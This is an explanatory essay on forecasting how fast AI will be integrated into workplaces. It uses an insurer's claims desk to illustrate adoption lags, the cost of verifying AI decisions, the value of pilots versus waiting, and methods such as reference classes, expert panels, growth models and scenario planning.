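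Erdil is right that a ten-year forecast should not hold capability fixed. A 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. But the larger figure also assumes that firms automate everything worthwhile within the ten years. If they automated only a third of it, the gain would be about 2 per cent, so the forecast still depends heavily on the lag.

### Know-how and permission

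Agents can now do much of the technical work of integration. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about half. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google for not releasing the code or the prompt, which was thousands of lines long, but agreed that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Connecting a claims tool to an insurer's records is similar work.

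Agents also need information that nobody has written down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which sets out the assumptions behind the normal technology view, notes that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit and that privacy rules may keep AI from using some of the rest. An agent could learn much of this as a new employee does, by working there for months and asking questions. In 2025, though, OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which strongly suggests that the models could not integrate themselves. Agents are improving so quickly that this is weaker evidence about 2027 than about 2025.

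Some habits change quickly once a product removes the need to learn anything. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The sudden rise suggests that much of the problem was a badly designed menu for choosing models, although Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low figure as evidence of slow diffusion.

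Legal permission is harder for agents to supply. An agent can write payment software, but it cannot take on the insurer's legal liability or repeal the New York law that requires a driver's hand on the wheel. In the earlier calculation for the claims desk, the median wait for all four conditions was 5.3 years. If agents immediately supplied everything except legal permission, the median would fall to two years, but one desk in ten would still be waiting after 6.6 years.

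*AI 2027* predicts that superintelligent AI will help overcome such obstacles by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. AI can help a company prepare an application to a regulator. But New York's governor withdrew the driverless taxi plan because it lacked political support, and better paperwork would not have changed the drivers' interests.

### Competition from new firms

Second Thoughts describes how AI could spread despite slow organisations. Start-ups, countries with few rules and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI early and take business from everyone else. New cotton mills similarly adopted electricity sooner than established ones.

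Displacing established firms can still take years. Suppose insurers built around AI have 1 per cent of a market, and their sales double every year relative to those of other insurers. After t years, the ratio of their sales to the others' is:

2^t / 99

New firms reach half the market after about 6.6 years. If the ratio of their market share to established firms' share grows by half each year instead, they need 11.3 years. Even that would be fast for an insurer, which needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims after a bad storm. Established firms may adopt AI sooner because they fear being overtaken, so new firms can speed up adoption well before they have many customers.

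Small firms may be unable to respond to competition by adopting AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small and medium-sized businesses employ 60 per cent of the world's workers but often lack the expertise, computing equipment and money to integrate AI. Some may close before they adopt it. Competition is weak where newcomers cannot enter the market, as at the American ports whose labour contract forbids full automation.

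Competitive pressure does not guarantee a benefit either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in legal services, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

*AI 2027* focuses mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules and know how to use their own products, and the rapid change in software development supports this part of the argument. The paper acknowledges that industrial uses face more barriers. Its forecast could therefore be right about AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most other employers.

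### The cost of checking

An organisation can let AI work alone when its mistakes are rare or cheap enough. Suppose a handler's check costs an insurer £10 and catches every wrong decision. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds £10. The last column shows how many cases the AI would have to handle without an error for the insurer to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking. It uses the same formula as the RAND calculation for driverless cars.

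| Cost of a wrong decision | Error rate at which checking stops paying | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 5% | 60 |
| £2,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| £20,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

A system that gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong could settle the cheapest claims on its own, but a handler should check the others. Frequent upgrades make the evidence harder to collect. If the supplier replaces the model after 3,000 cases, the insurer cannot be sure that the old record applies to the new version. The insurer can quickly test the new version on past claims, but such tests can be very misleading, as they were for Epic's sepsis tool.

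An insurer also can't decide which claims to check from average accuracy alone. If a system always fails on storm damage, the insurer can send those claims to a person, but if it fails unpredictably, a handler has to look at every claim. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote with others proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

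Checking AI's work is much easier in some fields. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in discrete geometry, and mathematicians could verify the proof without finding it themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts rapid progress in self-contained fields like mathematics but slow progress in messier ones. It also argues that adjustment costs probably rise with the speed of change, which could strengthen opposition in affected workplaces.

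Better AI could shorten the delays caused by checking AI's work more than those caused by law. An AI reviewer that reliably found another system's mistakes would reduce the work of checking in many trades at once. Anthropic's code reviewer is useful but still misses too many mistakes to do this.

### Why faster progress can delay a purchase

A firm may do better to wait even if today's AI would make money. Suppose a system costs 100 and saves 30 a year for five years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those savings are worth about 114 today, for a net gain of about 14. Suppose the firm could instead wait a year and buy a system that costs 60 and saves 40 a year for five years. The net gain would then be about 92 at the time of purchase, or 83 today. A firm that can choose only one system should wait, although it would buy the first one now if it expected nothing better.

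Waiting stops making sense when progress slows. If the best system after two years cost 55 and still saved 40 a year, waiting for it would be worth only about 80 today, so the firm should buy after one year. Competition can also make buying now the better choice, but in this example the firm would have to lose about 70 in profits from customers who left while it waited.

Uncertainty about next year's system makes waiting more attractive. Suppose it has an even chance of saving 80 a year or nothing, so the average saving is still 40. The firm would buy it only if it worked, so waiting would be worth about 111 instead of 83.

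Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds a more general model in which a firm can deploy AI now, wait or run a pilot. A firm that deploys now gets some benefit immediately, but its installation captures only a share of later progress, which Tewari calls ρ. This share is close to 1 if the firm can easily replace one AI model with another, and close to 0 if every upgrade means rebuilding the system. Leaving aside what the firm learns from using the system, faster expected progress favours waiting over deploying when:

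probability that adopting later will pay > ρ

If that probability is 80 per cent and the installation captures 20 per cent of later progress, news of faster progress makes waiting relatively more attractive. The table gives some of Tewari's illustrative results, with today's AI capability set at 1.

| Expected future capability | Share of progress captured (ρ) | Value of deploying | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting |
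|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | -0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

If the installation captures only 20 per cent of progress, raising expected capability from 1.8 to 2.4 adds about 0.11 to the value of deploying and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. If it captures most of the progress, the firm should deploy now at either level of expected capability.

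### When a pilot is better

A pilot costs money and brings little immediate benefit, but the firm can use what it learns later. In Tewari's model it is better than waiting if its cost p satisfies:

p < δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M - I, 0) - max(AkM - I, 0)]

k is the firm's present skill at using AI, ℓ is what the pilot adds, and M is how good AI turns out to be. A is the importance of the work, I is the cost of full deployment, δ discounts the future, and E denotes expected value. Each "max" is there because the firm can still decide not to deploy. The pilot is the best choice only if it is also worth more than deploying immediately.

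In the earlier example, suppose a pilot costing 10 teaches the firm enough to raise next year's savings from 40 to 45. The lessons are worth about 17 today, so a pilot followed by the purchase is worth about 90, compared with 83 for waiting. If next year's system had only an even chance of being useful, the lessons would be worth less than 9, which is below the pilot's cost.

The lessons also have to stay useful when the AI model changes. An insurer can learn which claims need human judgement, whether its files are complete and how to recognise a wrong decision. It gains much less from a demonstration that depends on the quirks of one model.

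Tewari invests in AI companies, and the model's numbers are not estimated from real firms. The model has only two dates and treats competition as a fixed cost of delay, so it cannot show how rivals would react to one another. It does offer a sensible explanation for why many firms might test AI without reorganising around it. But firms that were disappointed by AI could look the same from outside, so a forecaster would need to know what firms had learned from their pilots.

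The model also assumes that a firm cannot acquire know-how simply by waiting for better AI, but Aschenbrenner's argument contradicts this. If agents could learn the workplace and handle every upgrade themselves, ρ would be close to 1 and firms would have much less reason to wait. Until such agents arrive, expecting them could slow integration, because an insurer has little reason to pay this year for work that an agent may do cheaply next year.

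## Methods for forecasting deployment

An insurer deciding whether to wait for better AI needs to estimate when automatic settlement will work at a claims desk like its own. It can start from similar past cases, ask experts, build an economic model or prepare for several possible futures. None of these methods has much of a track record yet in forecasting the use of AI at work. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their target dates for anyone to check how accurate the probabilities are.

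### Reference classes

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster defines an outcome, collects past cases that involved a similar problem, and records how long each took and how many failed. The full range of these results is her starting estimate, which she then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case.

An experience of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows why this order matters. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew this when he made his own guess, but it was as optimistic as the rest, and the team ended up taking eight years.

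The average of a reference class hides how much its cases differ. Hybrid corn took about 4 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual use in Iowa and 13 years in Tennessee, while electric motors in American factories took 31. The average of 16 years describes none of the three well.

The weakness of the method is that the forecaster's choice of cases largely decides the forecast before she has looked at the tool. She could defend treating a claims tool as ordinary office software, which might lead her to expect integration within three years. She could also defend treating it as a machine taking over a task that many others depend on, as at AT&T, and then she might expect integration to take thirty years.

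It helps to write down why a case is included before looking up how long it took, and to calculate the answer for several reference classes. If the classes disagree, it is better to report the wider range. Missing failed cases are harder to correct for, because hardly anyone records the office systems that firms bought and abandoned.

### How accurate were past technology forecasts?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as correct and on time, but about 80 per cent of those on computing and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate to decades of steadily falling costs in those fields, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

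*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared many forecasts. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An insurer might therefore ask its claims handlers what could stop a project, but estimate the timing from records of earlier projects.

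The recent evidence is mostly about AI capability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, made up of specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that both kinds of forecaster underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. But the median forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed were mostly close.

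### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. The panel started with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many questions, participants give a median and a range, and explain their reasoning. Because the same people keep answering, the institute can score their forecasts later and see who changed their minds.

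One question is what share of American working hours generative AI will assist. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the question, gives the experts' median forecasts. The table lists them alongside estimates from the tracker of AI use.

| Date | Experts' median forecast | Tracker's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 4% | – |
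| January–February 2026 | – | 5.2% |
| August 2026 | – | 5.3% |
| 2027 | 8% | – |
| 2030 | 18% | – |

The experts' forecast for 2025 looks slightly low, but they expected use to grow faster than it did. The survey had shown them a starting figure of 2 per cent, from an early version of the research, so they were expecting use to double in about a year. A later version put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent. Murphy and colleagues take the midpoint, 4.1 per cent, and from there use grew by only about 16 per cent a year to August 2026.

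If use keeps growing by 16 per cent a year, it will reach about 6.4 per cent at the end of 2027 and 10 per cent at the end of 2030. To reach 18 per cent by the end of 2030, it would have to grow by 33 per cent a year, which is possible. The median expert gave a 1 in 4 chance that use in 2030 would be below 9 per cent. The public's median forecast was 10 per cent, which currently looks at least as good as the experts'.

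The growth rate is uncertain because workers choose their answers from brackets, according to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. Someone who used AI every workday for "1 to 4 hours" may have used it for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours that week. The question also misses work that AI does alone. If a system settles an insurance claim without a handler, no worker reports using AI for it, so this measure could level off just as AI becomes more deeply integrated into work.

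The panel's forecasts of AI capability have been too cautious. In spring 2026 its median expert forecast that AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier by September 2026.

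### How the wording changed the answer

A LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked participants to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. The institute first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario. But if everyone were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 per cent, even though nobody would think there was a 23 per cent chance that most of the panel would choose it. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*. Another complaint was that participants had to pick one of the three scenarios, even if they expected less progress than the slow one described.

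Wording can matter even more in long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect an adoption lag, but much of it probably comes from how the questions were framed. The full-automation date had been 2164 in a survey a year earlier, so it is a poor basis for planning.

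### Asking about capability and its effects separately

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3 per cent of invited experts completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

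Participants forecast the American economy under three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants were also told that law, custom or integration problems could delay the use of AI. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

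| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Working hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Working hours assisted by AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |

Even if AI could do most work better than people by 2030, the economists expected it to assist with only about a quarter of working hours that year. In their written reasons, they often cited the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. Most of them relied on much the same reference class, so if it is wrong for AI, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction and averaging them will not correct the error.

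Karger and colleagues attributed about 84 per cent of the variation in the growth forecasts to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 per cent to different views about growth in a given scenario, and only 0.3 per cent to different views about how likely rapid progress was. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become.

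An example helps explain the 0.3 per cent. Suppose two economists expect growth of 3.3 per cent with rapid progress and 2.4 per cent without it. One gives rapid progress a 5 per cent chance and the other 25 per cent. Despite this large disagreement about AI, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.18 percentage points. By contrast, the middle half of economists' actual forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

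If both had expected 15 per cent growth from rapid progress, the same disagreement would have separated their forecasts by 2.5 percentage points. The sample included few people with such views, so Cunningham may still be right about the wider public argument. Economists may also have taken the same label to mean different AI abilities, though Karger and colleagues think this affected the result only slightly.

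### Models that turn capability into output

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which calculates what would follow from a set of assumptions about AI. In the model, spending on chips and research adds to a stock of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software). As developers use more effective compute for training, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and each tenfold increase in that compute raises the share by roughly the same number of percentage points. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to match one person.

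Output depends on the tasks that people and digital workers complete, on ordinary capital such as buildings, and on a fixed resource such as land. A planner who wants the best outcome for consumers invests some of the output in more computing power, and the cycle repeats. Adding capital quickly costs extra, because part of the cost rises with the square of the amount added.

The model treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. It combines the amounts completed, T_i, into total labour input with this formula:

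T = (average of T_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The default value of ρ is -0.65. Suppose AI does a share f of tasks in unlimited quantity. If all the workers can move to the remaining tasks, labour input grows by a factor of (1 - f)^(-2.54). If nobody can move, the exponent is -1.54.

| Share of tasks AI does | Growth in labour input if workers can move | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.31 times | 1.18 times |
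| 30% | 2.47 times | 1.73 times |
| 50% | 5.81 times | 2.90 times |

With its default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider this extremely unlikely. They added three frictions to the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers cannot switch tasks. With all three, the model still predicts growth of 12 per cent a year once AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

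These frictions do not include the adoption lag. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that the model does not explicitly include diffusion. The table gives an idea of how much that matters. If AI can do 30 per cent of tasks but firms use it for only a third of them, the 10 per cent row applies. Labour input then grows 1.31 times instead of 2.47, a bigger reduction than from keeping every worker in place.

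The model's estimate of optimal investment is another reason for caution. It put the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $412 billion in capital investments that year, according to TechInformed. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may leave out something investors know. They recommend it for general lessons rather than precise predictions. It is useful for showing that growth could speed up well before full automation, but it is a poor guide to when that would happen.

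*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that does include diffusion. Users can choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, and how far it replaces workers. In the paper's three scenarios, American output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so readers can't learn from the model which one to expect. Anthropic's research institute published the work, and the company has an interest in how people see AI's future. But anyone who doubts the assumption about use can change it without changing the others.

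### Scenario planning and leading indicators

In scenario planning, an organisation starts with a decision and considers which futures would change it. An insurer might consider one future in which AI agents settle small claims by 2028, another in which a court forbids it, and a third in which the tools improve but customers insist on dealing with a person. It then looks for a plan that works tolerably in all three and decides in advance which events would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a serious crisis without agreeing how likely it is. They want these events to be observable, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

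Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so they have no accuracy record. Planners tend to choose comfortable scenarios, and readers tend to mistake vivid ones for forecasts. RAND calculated that the economy would grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year with AI agents than with AI limited to tools. RAND assumed that developers had solved the agents' safety problems, and said the result was not a prediction.

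The best indicators show a constraint loosening, which often happens before the results appear in economic statistics.

| Indicator | Change worth noticing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance terms | An insurer drops its exclusion for AI decisions, or a supplier agrees to pay for its product's mistakes | The cover may have a low limit |
| Payment rules | A payer accepts work that no person has checked | Payment can spread a tool that does little good, as with mammograms |
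| Procurement | Customers renew after a trial, switch off the old system or pay per finished case | A large contract may buy licences nobody uses |
| Hours of use | The same staff use the tool for more of the week | Hours can fall when the system starts working alone |

Announcements and adoption rates attract more attention than other signs of integration, but they are usually weaker evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives an insurer a 20 per cent chance of integrating AI within two years. She thinks 90 per cent of insurers that succeed would announce a pilot first, but so would 70 per cent of those that fail. An announcement should therefore raise her estimate only to 24 per cent. She also thinks 40 per cent of those that succeed, but only 5 per cent of those that fail, would first get their liability cover extended to automatic decisions. News of an extension alone should raise her estimate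 from 20 to 67 per cent.

### A forecast for a claims desk

Suppose an insurer with 40 claims handlers buys an AI system in January 2027, and at first the handlers check every decision. A forecaster has to estimate when automatic settlement will become routine.

She starts by defining a measurable outcome. For three months in a row, the system must settle at least half of household claims under £1,000, from first report to payment, with no person making the decision. Customers must not dispute these settlements more often than they disputed those decided by handlers. The number of handlers who log in to the system is not part of the measure.

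Her reference class is 20 earlier software projects at similar insurers. Twelve gave handlers a new tool, and eight took a decision away from them. The new system will take decisions away, so she gives the eight projects two thirds of the weight. She gives the other twelve the remaining third because eight cases are too few to rely on alone.

| Successful within | New tool (12 projects) | Decision taken away (8 projects) | Weighted share |
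|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 0 | 11% |
| 4 years | 7 | 2 | 36% |
| 6 years | 8 | 4 | 56% |
| 8 years | 9 | 5 | 67% |

Next she looks for the binding constraint and finds it in the insurer's contract with a reinsurer, a company that pays a fixed share of the insurer's claims. The contract requires a person to approve every payment. The system already did well on old claims, and the licence costs much less than the time it could save, so a more accurate or cheaper system would change very little until that clause is removed. The contract comes up for renewal each January. The reinsurer wants good evidence that fewer than 0.5 per cent of decisions are wrong, which requires at least 600 claims without an error. Some disputes also take months to appear.

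The forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the reinsurer drops the clause in January 2028, 25 per cent in 2029, 15 per cent in 2030 and 10 per cent in 2031. That leaves 10 per cent for never. Once the clause has gone, she gives the desk a 50 per cent chance of reaching the outcome within a year, 80 per cent within two years and 90 per cent within three, with no further chance after that. The probability of reaching it by the end of 2030 is then:

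(0.40 × 0.90) + (0.25 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.50) = 0.635

She averages these estimates with the reference class, giving each equal weight because she has no record showing which is better.

| By the end of | Reference class | Step-by-step estimate | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 11% | 20% | 16% |
| 2030 | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| 2032 | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| 2034 | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Later or never | 33% | 19% | 26% |

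The combined median is the end of 2030. Telling a manager only that date would leave out that the reference class alone gives a median in 2032, and that there is a 1 in 4 chance the desk will not get there by the end of 2034.

The renewal in January 2028 is the most important event to watch. If the reinsurer drops the clause then, the chance of success by the end of 2030 rises from 50 to 63 per cent. If the reinsurer keeps it, the chance falls to 41 per cent. The forecaster should also raise her estimate if the supplier offers to pay for wrong decisions, but she should hardly change it in response to a rival's press release about AI. She should lower it if disputes increase, or if the supplier replaces the model and the insurer has to start collecting evidence again.

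The insurer can reorganise the whole desk now, wait until rivals have succeeded, or go in stages. Under the staged plan, it takes a one-year licence, audits the system's decisions, tidies the claims files and negotiates with the reinsurer, but doesn't reorganise until the clause is gone. The table gives invented net gains for each choice, in thousands of pounds.

| Choice | Success by end of 2028 | Success in 2029–2032 | Later or never | Expected gain |
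|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise now | 1,500 | 300 | -1,200 | 12 |
| Wait for rivals | 200 | 200 | 0 | 136 |
| Go in stages | 1,000 | 600 | -150 | 424 |

Going in stages has the highest expected gain here. It would still be the best choice if the forecaster used only the reference class (an expected gain of £314,000) or only the step-by-step estimate (£530,000), so the insurer can act without settling which forecast is right. Even if the insurer were certain to succeed by 2032, reorganising now would be better than going in stages only if the chance of success by the end of 2028 were above 37.5 per cent, more than twice the forecaster's estimate.
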